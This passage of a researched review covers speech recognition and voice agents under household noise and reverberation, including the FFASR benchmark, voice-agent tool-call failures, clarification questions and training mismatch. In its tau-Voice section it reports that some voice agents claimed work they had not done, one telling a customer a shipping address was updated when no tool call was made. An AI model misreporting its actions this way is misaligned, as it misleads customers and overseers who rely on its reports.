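The office error rates are higher than those in the middle SNR band, which is puzzling because reverberation of 0.3 to 0.9 seconds rarely does so much harm alone. The office clips probably contained a lot of noise too, but the paper does not give their SNR. It also lacks separate scores for the three wall treatments, so it is impossible to tell whether simulation works equally well in a bare room and a furnished one.

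### How far the results apply to homes

FFASR cannot show how much of the damage comes from reverberation and how much from noise. The step from 4.4% to 10.1% adds a room, distance, noise, hiss and the 70 Hz filter all at once. Differences between bands may also reflect both causes. The program sorts clips after simulating them, so the low band probably contains more distant talkers, whose speech is also less clear. The paper reports room statistics only for all the clips together, not for each band. Separating the causes would take four versions of every clip: clean, with reverberation only, with noise only, and with both. This would also show whether the two distortions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as the "nine" example suggests.

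Every voice in FFASR is 60 dB at the source, so the benchmark includes no soft-spoken people and nobody who raises their voice over a running tap. Measurements by Pearsons and colleagues imply that people speak about 7 dB louder in a kitchen with 60 dB of noise than in a quiet room. In the example room, that would raise the SNR from 5 dB, which is in FFASR's low band, to 12 dB, at the top of the middle band. The low band therefore represents a harsher situation than its SNR suggests. An ordinary living room is closer to the high band, which just includes the example room's 15 dB, so the high band's 10.1% error rate is a better guide to everyday use than the low band's 41.3%.

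Thirteen of the 15 talkers are not native speakers of English. The 4.4% error rate on echo-free speech shows that their accents cause little trouble on their own, but accents may do more harm when noise has already removed half the cues, and FFASR has too few native talkers to check this. All 15 talkers also read prepared sentences aloud. Tay and colleagues found that reverberation does more damage to conversation than to reading, so models might make more errors on conversational requests.

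The rooms are larger than those in most homes. They average 129 cubic metres, about two and a half times the volume of the example room, and the paper gives no separate score for living spaces. It also gives two volumes for the smallest room, 53 cubic metres in the description and 17 in the table of statistics. The table's highest SNR, 88.9 dB, is impossible for speech at this level over 35 to 40 dB of hiss, so at least one clip seems to have had no hiss added. The average SNR is 10.5 dB, so such clips can hardly have affected the results.

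A real smart speaker may also do better because it usually has several microphones and can combine them to favour sound from the talker's direction. FFASR supplies a single channel, and all 24 systems accept only one. The model card for Transcribe, an open recogniser from Cohere (2026), describes the usual approach of averaging several channels into one before the model receives them.

Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator, and the eighth works for Hugging Face. Treble's launch statement for the benchmark also advertises ready-made far-field speech for training recognisers (Treble Technologies, 2026). A finding that distance greatly reduces accuracy, and that simulation faithfully reproduces its effects, helps sell both products. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the audio is secret. The statement also lists competing speech among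 the conditions tested, but the paper describes one talker per clip and leaves multiple talkers for later.

Real recordings nevertheless give similar results. In *Beyond the Lab* (2026), Finnur Pind, the founder of Treble Technologies, reports a comparison that George Saon of IBM presented at a joint webinar. In recordings of real meetings, word error rates were about 2.5 to 4 times as high from distant microphones as from close ones. In FFASR, the error rate is 2.3 times the near-field rate in the high band and 4.7 times in the middle band, so the real meetings fall in between. The comparison with FFASR is loose, because people in meetings interrupt each other and the close recordings were harder to transcribe to start with. Even so, these results make it unlikely that the simulator has greatly exaggerated the problem, at least outside the low band.

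FFASR also lacks a published human baseline, and some of the words in the low band may be beyond any listener. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) compares Whisper with human listeners by the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which half the words are recognised correctly. Its German tests include several rooms with reverberation and noise from a particular direction. The same comparison on FFASR could supply the missing baseline, and would show how far a better recogniser could reduce the errors and where only a quieter room would help.

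### Systems newer than the September results

The averages above are a snapshot of Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, a public ranking that keeps changing. Anyone can submit a model hosted on Hugging Face, and a moderator must approve each request before the model runs on the hidden test set. The page also shows how the order of the systems changes from the easiest condition to the hardest.

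The September averages predate Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 28 October. They also leave out every system available only as an online service, including some of the most accurate recognisers, because testing one would mean sending the secret audio to its owner. One such system, StepAudio 3 ASR from the Chinese company StepFun, ranked first on an index of ordinary transcription accuracy in September (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026). Its word error rate was 1.7%, against 4.7% for its predecessor. That gain may or may not carry over to a voice from across the room. Among FFASR's 15 leading systems, error rates on clean speech were so close together that they gave little indication of which systems would cope with distance.

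## What distorted speech does to a voice assistant

A wrong word in a transcript does little harm until someone acts on it, and a voice agent acts within seconds. It acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, such as a delivery order with the address filled in. The harm depends on which word the distortion changes. In "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street", mishearing "a" as "the" does no harm, but mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" sends the package to the wrong house.

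In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) use this delivery request to show that distortion can disrupt what the assistant understands, whose words it follows and when it acts.

### Wrong word, wrong speaker, wrong moment

"Fifteen" and "fifty" start alike, and the final "n" in "fifteen" is one of the main differences between them. Stress is a weaker clue because English speakers often move the stress in "fifteen" to the first syllable when a stressed word follows, as in "fifteen Oak Street". In the example room, reverberation and a running tap can hide the final "n" of "fifteen" as easily as that of "nine".

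An assistant can also transcribe every word correctly and still follow the wrong person. If the user says "fifteen" and then someone else in the room says "fifty", the second number can look like a correction. *Still Between Us?* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), cited by Ivry and colleagues, found that assistants do mistake a bystander's interjection for a correction by the user. Such speech is harder to reject when the user is far from the microphone, because their voice is no longer clearly louder than the others.

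*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured a related weakness in three commercial voice agents. During each call, simulated customers coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" or said something like "hold on" to another person. xAI's agent correctly ignored these sounds 57% of the time, Google's 54% and OpenAI's 6%. In one call, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent broke off its question to reply, "Sure, take your time."

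Many assistants take a pause as the sign that the user has finished, so noise can make them respond at the wrong time. When noise hides the faint end of a sentence, the assistant acts on half a request. For example, if a user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and noise covers the last two words, the assistant may order a delivery to number 50 before the user can object. Ivry and colleagues describe a similar case from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), in which an early tool call kept an outdated destination although the user had corrected it. Noise can also delay a response, because an assistant whose speech detector mistakes a running tap for speech keeps waiting for the user to finish.

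Speech recognisers can also add words to a request that is cut off. When Tay and colleagues cut recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word, recognisers sometimes completed the sentence. On a measure of invented or altered meaning, the seven recognisers had error rates of 6.1% to 12.4% on the English recordings. As an example of the danger, the team describes an agent that has to tell "delete" from "delete all".

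### Transcribing first or taking in sound directly

Most voice assistants use one of two designs. A chain transcribes speech with a recogniser, passes the transcript to a language model and converts the reply into speech. A direct-audio model processes the sound itself, without a transcript.

Context can repair some errors in either design. A language model that receives "turn of the kitchen light" can easily work out the command. But if "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" is transcribed with "fifty", the request still makes sense, so the model can't detect the mistake without other information, such as an address book that lists only number 15. A chain that passes on a single transcript also discards the recogniser's uncertainty. The recogniser may have rated "fifteen" almost as likely, but the language model receives only "fifty". A direct-audio model could in principle weigh both words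 against the address book, and it can also use the voice itself to help tell the user from a bystander. If noise has covered the number completely and nothing else determines it, neither design can recover it.

People and software can inspect the chain's transcript. Tay and colleagues argue that this makes explicit transcription a safeguard, since errors inside a direct-audio model may be harder to detect and correct.

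In 2024, chains were clearly ahead of direct-audio models. *VoiceBench* gave a chain of Whisper large-v3 and a small Llama model an overall score of 79.1 out of 100 on spoken requests, against 55.7 for the best open direct-audio model. The chain also held up best under muffled sound, reverberation and noise, perhaps because transcription removes some noise before the text reaches the language model. But several direct-audio models did badly on speech of any kind. LLaMA-Omni, built from the same recogniser and language model as the chain, scored 74.3 on written requests and 37.5 on spoken ones. The audio version of GPT-4o was already within a point of a chain that used its text version.

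The chains had lost their lead by 2026. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 313 written requests, each with a known correct tool call, into synthetic speech. They gave three models each request as text, as audio, and as a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. The table shows the models' tool-call accuracy in percent.

| Model | Written request | Direct audio | Transcript first |
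|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The two designs never differ by more than 1.5 points on this clean speech. Direct audio seems to have the advantage in noise. In *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a simulated caller held whole conversations with 12 agents about airline bookings, human resources and IT support. A task counted as complete only if the agent left a database in exactly the right state. On clean audio, seven chains completed 51% of tasks on average, and three direct systems that also generate their own speech completed 52%.

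The team then repeated 90 of the 213 scenarios, three times each, with coffee-shop noise, a French accent, or both. Noise alone cut task completion by 10 points for the chains and 4 for the direct systems. Noise and accent together cut it by 19 points for the chains and no more than 5 for the direct systems. Both designs got worse at timing their replies, the ability that declined most often. Coffee-shop noise normally includes other people's voices, so some of the decline may come from competing speech.

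Misheard details probably explain much of the chains' loss. Across the seven chains, accuracy on names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Chains that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, and the others completed 60%. The sample is small, and the chains differ in their language models as well as their recognisers. The two most robust chains lost mostly on timing, as the direct systems did, so a better recogniser may close most of the gap.

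However, not all direct-audio models are robust. *TELEVAL* tested 12 of them on spoken factual questions, without multiple-choice options, under 11 acoustic conditions, including reverberation, babble, distance and packet loss. Average accuracy under the worst settings ranged from 10.7% for SpeechGPT-2.0-preview to 57.0% for MiMo-Audio. These scores depend on both speech understanding and factual knowledge, because a model that lacks the relevant fact fails even if it understands the question. But GPT-4o's audio version ranked first on the benchmark's general-knowledge questions and only seventh under distortion, so knowledge alone does not determine the ranking.

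### Failures that noise does not explain

Laskar and colleagues tested the effect of background noise by mixing their synthetic requests with recordings from places such as kitchens, living rooms, cafés and cars, at SNRs from 20 down to 5 dB. Each noisy request had a clean version with the same correct tool call. Qwen3-Omni, the one model in this test, lost only a little accuracy as the noise got louder.

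The noise may have been easy to ignore. The team checked the clips with Whisper, whose word error rate was 3.4% to 4.9% without noise, depending on the synthetic voice. With noise it was 4.3% to 8.2% at 5 dB and almost the same at 20 dB. Since 15 dB more noise made little difference to Whisper, the noise probably covered few of the words that mattered. The result is good evidence that moderate noise need not damage tool calls, but it is little evidence about noise that hides a number.

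The models lost most of their points even when the requests were written. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live fell 27 points short of a perfect score on text and lost another 2.6 points when the same requests arrived as clean speech. Speech therefore accounts for about 9% of its total shortfall, compared with 12% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 5% for Qwen3-Omni. Rewriting the requests to be ambiguous did far more harm, lowering Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on text from 62.2% to 37.6%.

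*τ-Voice* measures the effect of noise separately from other difficulties in live conversation. Ray and colleagues adapted 278 customer-service tasks from a text benchmark, where the reasoning model GPT-5 completes 85%. The three voice agents completed 31% to 51% over a clean telephone line, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions together. The team also added each difficulty alone to the 114 retail tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

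| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean line | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise only | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Interruptions and stray speech only | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All together | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Background sound averaged 15 dB below the speech, the same ordinary SNR as at the smart speaker in the example room. About once a minute a phone, dog or car horn came in much louder, and the simulator also muffled some sentences and dropped short pieces of sound. Yet the average loss was 4 points, or about five tasks, and chance can produce differences of that size. For example, xAI's agent did 4 points better with interruptions than without, and when the team pooled two runs, OpenAI's clean score was 68% instead of 71%.

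Ray and colleagues also read failed calls on tasks that most agents completed on a clean line but not under realistic conditions. Of 48 such failures, they traced 16 to the agent's transcription and another 16 to its reasoning. Some agents reported work they had not done, including one that told a customer it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call.

A voice assistant's results vary a lot by chance, even on clean audio. *EVA-Bench* ran every clean scenario five times. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the benchmark's accuracy standard at least once in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row was 28%. So a single failure beside a running tap is weak evidence that the noise caused it. To isolate the effect of noise, a tester has to run the same request several times with the noise and several times without it.

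These results apply to speech close to the microphone. *τ-Voice* and *From Text to Voice* add no reverberation, and the noise test in *EVA-Bench* adds only coffee-shop sound. Recognisers make several times as many errors on speech from across a room, so the damage to agents could be much larger there. All three tests also use synthetic voices, which can be easier to recognise than real ones. Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the same words as real children, and Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the children.

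### When the assistant should ask

Ivry and colleagues group distortions by their effect on the correct answer, because the assistant's best response depends on that effect. If a tap is running but "fifteen" is still audible, the assistant should place the same order as it would in silence. If the noise hides the number and the assistant can't infer it from anything else, it should ask. A third kind of distortion changes the correct answer. In their example, the assistant counts the people speaking, so adding a voice changes the correct count. At home, a user might ask whether the tap is still on, and the assistant would need the noise to answer.

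*TELEVAL* includes a task in which models have to interpret the sounds around a conversation, and the best of the 12 models scored 22%. Models can also detect a sound but mishandle it. When one question contained a sneeze, Kimi-Audio described the sneeze instead of answering the question.

Whether distorted speech can still be understood depends partly on the listener. People who transcribed a sample of the recordings from Tay and colleagues' benchmark got only 4.7% of the text wrong, far less than the recognisers did under most conditions. Most of those distortions therefore left the words recoverable, and an assistant that asked the user to repeat everything would be compensating for a weak recogniser.

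The time needed to fix a mistake also matters. Suppose a question takes the user five seconds and a misdirected parcel takes twenty minutes to sort out. If the question always settles the matter, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong number exceeds 5 in 1,200, or about 0.4%. Asking never saves time if the mistake is a lamp that the user can correct in five seconds. This rule requires a reliable estimate of the assistant's uncertainty, but recognisers can assign high confidence to text they have invented.

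Tests suggest that models ask for clarification too rarely. Ivry and colleagues report that *Pardon?* (2026), by Huang and colleagues, found models that answered questions well but failed to ask for clarification when essential information was missing. Laskar and colleagues used a second set of 300 requests, some of which needed a tool and some a direct answer or a question. Qwen3-Omni called a tool in 92.7% of the cases that needed one, but correctly made no call in only 43.9% of the cases that did not. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was better balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

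Asking customers to repeat or spell out what they said does not always correct a mishearing either. Ray and colleagues instructed every agent to have customers spell out names and email addresses, and to ask again if the account lookup failed. Identifying the customer was still the main obstacle, because agents got names wrong even when customers spelled them letter by letter. In one successful call, the agent first tried an email address the customer had never given, then asked for the customer's name and postcode and found the account about a minute into the call.

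Other tests cover only part of the process. *Interactive ASR* (2026) checks whether spoken feedback corrects a transcript, and *τ-Elicit* (2026) follows details through a conversation until the agent enters them in a database. Ivry and colleagues point out that a corrected transcript does not prove that the assistant placed the right order, or that it had not already placed a wrong one.

A proposed procedure called TRACE checks the whole conversation. In its example, a user requests a delivery to 15 Oak Street. The tester takes ten recordings of the request and copies each one, replacing "fifteen" with silence. The same assistant handles both versions from a fresh start, and the simulated user follows the same rules for replying each time. An attempt succeeds only if the assistant ends with exactly one order for 15 Oak Street and breaks no rule on the way. Placing a wrong order breaks a rule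 even if the assistant later cancels it, and so does guessing the number, even correctly. All the counts in the example are hypothetical.

| Outcome in ten conversations | Original recording | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order in place at the end | 10 | 8 |
| Assistant broke a rule | 1 | 2 |
| Success | 9 | 6 |
| Average extra turns for the user | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the original recordings, the assistant orders correctly in nine of ten conversations and has to replace a wrong order in the other, a success rate of 90%. With the number removed, it asks for the number in eight conversations. Six users answer and get their delivery, and two refuse to continue. In the other two conversations, the assistant correctly guesses "fifteen". Success falls to 60% because the guesses count as failures; checking only the final orders would give 80%. The other two failures come from the users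 who gave up, which a less tiresome question might prevent but a better recogniser could not.

In the example, the user's reply reaches the assistant without added distortion, but at home the tap is probably still running. Ivry and colleagues suggest replacing a request to repeat the whole instruction with a targeted question, "What is the street number?" This question saves the user effort, but it invites a one-word reply, and recognisers do badly on very short speech. Tay and colleagues measured word error rates from 38.7% to 73.9% on 318 English clips of fewer than six words, with no added distortion. Asking the user to repeat the whole instruction might therefore work better in a noisy kitchen. A tester could find out by trying both requests with the noise continuing through the reply.

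## Why models trained on clean speech fail in homes

Noise and reverberation can destroy the information that distinguishes words, and then neither a person nor a model can recover the words. Often, though, a person can still understand speech that a model can't, as with most of the distorted recordings that Tay and colleagues tested. The usual explanation is mismatch, a difference between the sounds in a model's training recordings and those it receives in use.

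### The mismatch argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Training teaches a model which features of the sound predict the right answer in its training recordings.
2. A home weakens, alters or removes some of those features.
3. If the training recordings never called for other features, the model has learned little about how to use them.
4. The model's accuracy therefore falls in a home, even on words that a person there could make out.
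5. A test on clean recordings cannot reveal this weakness, because the features the model relies on are intact there.

In clean recordings, "stir" differs from "sir" by a short, nearly silent gap after the "s" and a small burst of hiss at the end of the "t". The burst is less reliable because it can be faint. Suppose the gap identifies the word correctly 99% of the time and the burst 90% of the time, the two cues err independently, and the words are equally common. The best rule weights each cue by the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 for the gap and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the burst. A model with these weights follows the gap whenever the cues disagree, so it is right 99% of the time on clean speech.

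In a living room, reflections of the "s" in "stir" continue into the silent gap before the "t". If they hide the gap in every "stir", the model always outputs "sir" and is right half the time, although the burst of the "t" alone would still identify 90% of the words.

If half the training recordings come from reverberant rooms, a gap is still strong evidence for "stir", but a missing gap is only weak evidence for "sir", with a weight of 0.7. When the gap is missing, the burst therefore determines which word the model chooses.

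| Training recordings | Accuracy on clean speech (%) | Accuracy in the living room (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 99 | 50 |
| Half clean, half reverberant | 94.5 | 90 |

The model that fails in the living room would score higher on a clean test. The example exaggerates the drawback of mixed training, because a recogniser given a whole sentence could estimate from it how quickly sounds die away in the room, as Watkins's listeners did. It could then ignore a missing gap only where reflections would have filled it.

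Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third is more vulnerable, since it depends on what the training recordings contain.

### The 2021 emotion study

Gao and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch in emotion recognition. They merged five public collections of acted English speech and sorted the clips into happy, angry, neutral and sad, with a fifth class for fear and disgust. They placed each clip at a random point in a five-second window and made four versions of the material:

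- 8,788 clean clips;
- 17,576 clips weakened by up to 12 dB and mixed with noise recorded in real homes, two for each clean clip;
- 8,493 clips with artificial reverberation;
- 13,902 clips with all three distortions.

The team put a random 80% of the clips in each class into the training set and the rest into the test set. A network trained only on the clean clips had an F1 score of 73.84% on clean test clips, but 17.51% on 2,216 clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity talks and interviews on YouTube. Random guessing among the five classes would score about 20%.

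A second network, trained on all four versions, reached 88.0% accuracy and an F1 score of 87.9% on the mixed test. The table shows its accuracy on clean clips and how much each kind of distortion changed it, with the overall F1 score in the last row.

| Class | Clean clips (%) | Change with weakening and noise (points) | Change with reverberation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 92.6 | −0.4 | −12.4 |
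| Angry | 92.3 | +0.1 | −7.5 |
| Neutral | 95.9 | −4.6 | −5.2 |
| Sad | 94.9 | −6.3 | −1.1 |
| Fear or disgust | 88.9 | −9.9 | −10.5 |
| All, accuracy | 92.9 | −4.5 | −7.3 |
| All, F1 | 93.2 | −7.1 | −5.6 |

Of the four target emotions, sad speech lost the most from weakening and noise, at 6.3 points, and the least from reverberation. Gao and colleagues point out that the sad clips were already quieter, so the same cut in level left them closer to the noise. Happy and angry speech lost almost nothing from weakening and noise, but lost 12.4 and 7.5 points from reverberation. The team gives no separate score for clips with all three distortions, but its other figures imply an accuracy of about 86%.

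### Weaknesses in the evidence

The fall from 73.84% to 17.51% may have little to do with acoustics. VoxCeleb has different speakers from the acted clips, and they speak spontaneously instead of performing an emotion. The classes are also less balanced, with 216 angry clips and 500 clips in each of the other classes. VoxCeleb was designed to identify speakers, and the team does not explain where the emotion labels came from. Interviewees also tend to have a microphone close by, so these clips poorly represent speech from across a living room.

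Two further tests would have helped to isolate the effect of the acoustics, but the team reports neither. One would have tested the clean-trained network on the team's distorted clips, and the other would have used VoxCeleb to test the network trained on all versions.

The high scores on the mixed test are also doubtful. Each happy clip, for example, existed in six versions, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether they kept all versions of a recording on the same side of the split. If they divided the clips at random, the chance that none of a test clip's other five versions went into training is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so nearly every test clip would have had another version in the training set. That could help explain why the network trained on all versions scored 93.2% on clean test clips, about 19 points more than the clean-trained network. Another possible reason is that it had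 over five times as many training clips.

By accident, none of the clips with all three distortions expressed fear or disgust, so the network could have learned that heavy distortion rules out that class. The team also added reverberation to these clips after the noise instead of before it, which is unrealistic.

It is unclear from the study which distortion does more harm. Reverberation lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, compared with 4.5 for weakening with noise, but weakening with noise lowered the F1 score more, by 7.1 points compared with 5.6. The paper's introduction swaps the two accuracy figures.

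### Emotions missing from the training set

A training set can also lack labels that the model needs. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues chained three networks trained only on happy, angry, neutral and sad speech. The chain correctly classified 94.7% of undistorted clips of these emotions, and about 88% when the test also included distorted clips. Its accuracy fell much further, to 56.2%, on the full test, which also included fear and disgust. The chain had no label for either emotion, so it got all of those clips wrong.

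The team's remedy was a detector that rejects a clip if the network's internal response to it is far from the typical response for every class. To test it, the team added calm speech, which was absent from training. The detector raised the F1 score of the five-class network from 77.78% to 86.64%. It raised the score of a four-class network, which had never been trained on fear or disgust, from 65.86% to 76.66%. Training on examples of unwanted emotions therefore helped more than trying to reject them later.

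The detector's benefit is puzzlingly large. If the other clips were a fifth of the original material, only about 240 of the 9,995 clips in the combined test can have been calm. Mislabelling all of them should lower the score by a few points, not ten.

### One voice at four distances

An earlier experiment is smaller but gives better evidence for the mismatch argument, because it keeps the voice the same. For the master's thesis *Speech-Based Emotion Recognition*, Gao (2019) trained two classifiers to separate happy or angry speech from neutral or sad speech, one on 6,552 clean acted clips and the other on those clips plus distorted copies. Gao then recorded one person speaking spontaneously at four distances from a microphone in an ordinary room. The table also includes a close-microphone test on TESS, a collection of acted speech that neither classifier was trained on.

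| Test | Trained on clean clips (%) | Trained with distorted copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TESS, close microphone | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Live speech, 0.5 m | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| Live speech, 1.5 m | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| Live speech, 3 m | 30.0 | 74.0 |
| Live speech, 6 m | 30.2 | 52.8 |

The two classifiers performed indistinguishably on the clean test, but their accuracy differed by 44 points at 3 m, as expected from the argument.

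At 3 m, the clean-trained classifier did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. It must have labelled most of the clips neutral or sad. One likely reason is that it relied on loudness. Gao selected the 100 features that worked best on clean clips, and these included 13 of the 16 available measures of sound energy. In a studio, an energetic voice usually means happiness or anger, but a microphone 3 m away receives less energy whatever the speaker's mood. Gao did not test this explanation.

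The experiment was limited to one speaker and, judging by the percentages, about 50 clips at each distance. Gao labelled all the clips happy because the speaker felt "calm and slightly joyful". A classifier that favoured "happy or angry" for distant speech would therefore have done well, and the experiment could not have revealed this bias because it had no sad or neutral clips at a distance.

In another test in the thesis, an early version of the classifier correctly labelled 98% of 211 live clips as neutral or sad. When a laptop played the same clips back to the microphone from half a metre away, its accuracy fell to 38%. The speech was the same, so the loudspeaker and the second recording must have caused the drop.

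### Recognisers trained on web audio

The mismatch argument applies more easily to a classifier trained on a few thousand studio clips than to current recognisers. Whisper was trained on a vast amount of internet audio, and Qwen3-ASR on 40 million hours of recordings, according to Lebryk and colleagues. Collections that large must include recordings from noisy streets and echoing halls, so the argument's third premise does not strictly hold for these models.

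Training on varied audio helps a great deal. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested a recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Its word error rate on real customer calls to banks was 66.44%, and most of the errors were words that nobody had spoken. After further training on 54 hours of real calls, the rate fell to 10.27%. The calls also differ from audiobooks in vocabulary and style, so acoustics explain only part of this improvement.

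Recognisers trained on web audio do much better than those trained on clean speech, but distance and reverberation still make them less accurate. Tay and colleagues found this in the seven systems they tested, including Whisper and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Much web audio probably comes from people who kept a microphone close because they wanted an audience to hear them. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and Lebryk and colleagues call on developers to publish more about their training data.

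Average scores can also hide rare, severe failures. When Tay and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio with gradually increasing reverberation, the error rate for the worst tenth of clips rose faster than the average. A smart speaker with this problem would usually work but occasionally fail completely.

A public test can reward models for relying on cues that exist only in that test. Lebryk and colleagues studied 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. The six models with the lowest word error rates, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of those mistakes, while models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The researchers also silenced spoken numbers in audiobook recordings, and the top models still wrote the correct number about 40% of the time. The models did so less often when an unfamiliar voice read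 the same sentences, so they were responding partly to the sound of the benchmark recordings.

Qwen3-ASR showed little of this behaviour, and most of the models that showed it strongly had trained on less than a million hours. The team suggests that more training data may prevent it, but has not established how it arises.

### Larger models

Larger models usually lose less accuracy in bad conditions, as Goswami found for Whisper in reverberation. *SQuTR* (2026), a test of spoken search queries, shows the same trend in noise. When the SNR fell from 20 to 0 dB, the word error rate rose from 10.57% to 26.48% for Whisper tiny (39 million parameters) and from 8.30% to 18.19% for Whisper base (74 million). The best of the larger versions had an error rate of 7.75% at 0 dB.

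*UAF* (2026) describes a speech model in three sizes, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. At 20 dB, the 7-billion and 30-billion versions had almost the same word error rate, 1.24% and 1.26%. At 2 dB, their rates rose to 15.03% and 5.34%, and the 3-billion version's was 38.24%. The task was to transcribe one particular person, identified by a sample of their voice, so these results may apply more to competing speech than to household noise such as a running tap.

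These results fit the mismatch argument if larger networks learn more of the secondary cues, such as the burst after the gap, from the same recordings. They also give another reason for caution about clean tests, since the two larger *UAF* models looked equally good in quiet conditions.

Factors other than size also matter. *Oído* (2026) presents a recogniser small enough to run on a five-dollar chip. Over 14 conditions with noise or reverberation, it made 31% to 45% fewer errors than Whisper tiny.en and Moonshine tiny, two small recognisers running on a laptop. Kitchen and living-room noise at 5 dB raised its error rate by only one or two percentage points, but strong reverberation and distance were still among its hardest conditions. These results support the suggestion by Saini and colleagues that better training could make small models more robust.

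### Losing robustness through fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a general model by training it further on a smaller set of recordings for a particular language or task. If that set is clean or narrow, the mismatch between training data and home audio can return.

In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), the training clips were cut to match subtitles and began with a median of 0.04 seconds of silence, while the test clips began with 1.92 seconds on average. Before fine-tuning, Whisper estimated a probability of more than 90% that silent input contained no speech. Afterwards, its estimate was 8.8%. The fine-tuned model filled the opening silence with phrases common in its training data, such as "Es ist" ("It is"), and transcribed normally once the talker began.

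Shortening the opening silence to 0.3 seconds removed seven of eight such errors and lowered the word error rate from 30.47% to 27.34%. Training the model to match the original Whisper's outputs as well as the new transcripts also solved the problem, leaving no invented text in 5,750 clips. A home device that starts recording before its user speaks would have the same problem.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on speech it already handled. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026), training a recogniser on recordings from a new subject area improved its performance in that area but raised its errors on the speech it had learned first. Adapting with text alone, or mixing text with recordings in each training batch, limited this increase in errors.

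Better settings can keep fine-tuning on small amounts of data from making a model worse. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), a first attempt at such fine-tuning raised Whisper's average error rate above its original 29.7%. Fine-tuning with better settings lowered it to 26.0%.

### Synthetic training speech

Speech synthesisers can cheaply produce training recordings with exact transcripts and no privacy problems. But synthetic speech is usually clean and fluent, and it can differ from human speech in ways that listeners barely notice.

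In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same emotion classifier on either human speech or synthetic versions of the same sentences. Annotators removed synthetic clips whose emotion was unclear. The table shows accuracy in percent on three collections of human emotional speech and on synthetic versions of two of them.

| Training speech | Human IEMOCAP | Human RAVDESS | Human TESS | Synthetic IEMOCAP | Synthetic TESS |
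|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 71.28 | 77.88 | 99.64 | 49.58 | 15.31 |
| Synthetic | 55.67 | 22.12 | 15.00 | 89.20 | 91.84 |

Each classifier did well on the kind of speech it had trained on and much worse on the other. TESS has seven emotions, so 15% is about chance. A simple probe of the underlying model's internal representation distinguished synthetic from human speech with 99.81% balanced accuracy but identified emotion with only 59.86%. The representation evidently reflects how a clip was made more clearly than its emotion.

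Speech recognisers also make more errors on recordings that differ from their training data. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on cloned children's voices had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic test clips and 16.4% on real children. Similarly, a recogniser trained on one collection of real children's speech had an error rate of 8.8% on that collection and 21.7% on another.

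Speech language models that act on requests seem to lose less accuracy. *VoxMind* (2026) tested an agent on 150 requests, once with a synthetic voice and once with human recordings. The agent chose the right tool for 93.33% of the synthetic requests and 86.00% of the human ones, and filled in the details correctly for 67.33% of the synthetic requests and 60.67% of the human ones. Only 20 of the human recordings had deliberate background noise, and another 40 contained stuttering or hesitation, so the gap does not measure the effect of acoustics alone.

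Other models show no consistent gap between synthetic and human speech. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), models that replied in text scored 7.5% better, in relative terms, on synthetic speech than on the human recordings it was based on. When the same models replied in speech, they scored 2.5% worse on the synthetic speech.

Adding room effects to synthetic speech does not remove the mismatch with real recordings. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues generated 54 hours of synthetic bank calls and convolved them with measured room impulse responses. Training the audiobook recogniser on these calls in the usual way lowered its word error rate on real calls from 66.44% to 36.71%, compared with 10.27% after training on real recordings.

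The team then tried reinforcement learning. The model produced four transcripts of each clip, and training favoured those with fewer errors than the group's average. Adding this step after ordinary training lowered the error rate to 20.21%. The team argues that ordinary training makes the model reproduce every word of the transcript, even where the synthetic sound is faulty, which teaches it to write words the audio doesn't support. Scoring whole transcripts makes these local faults matter less.

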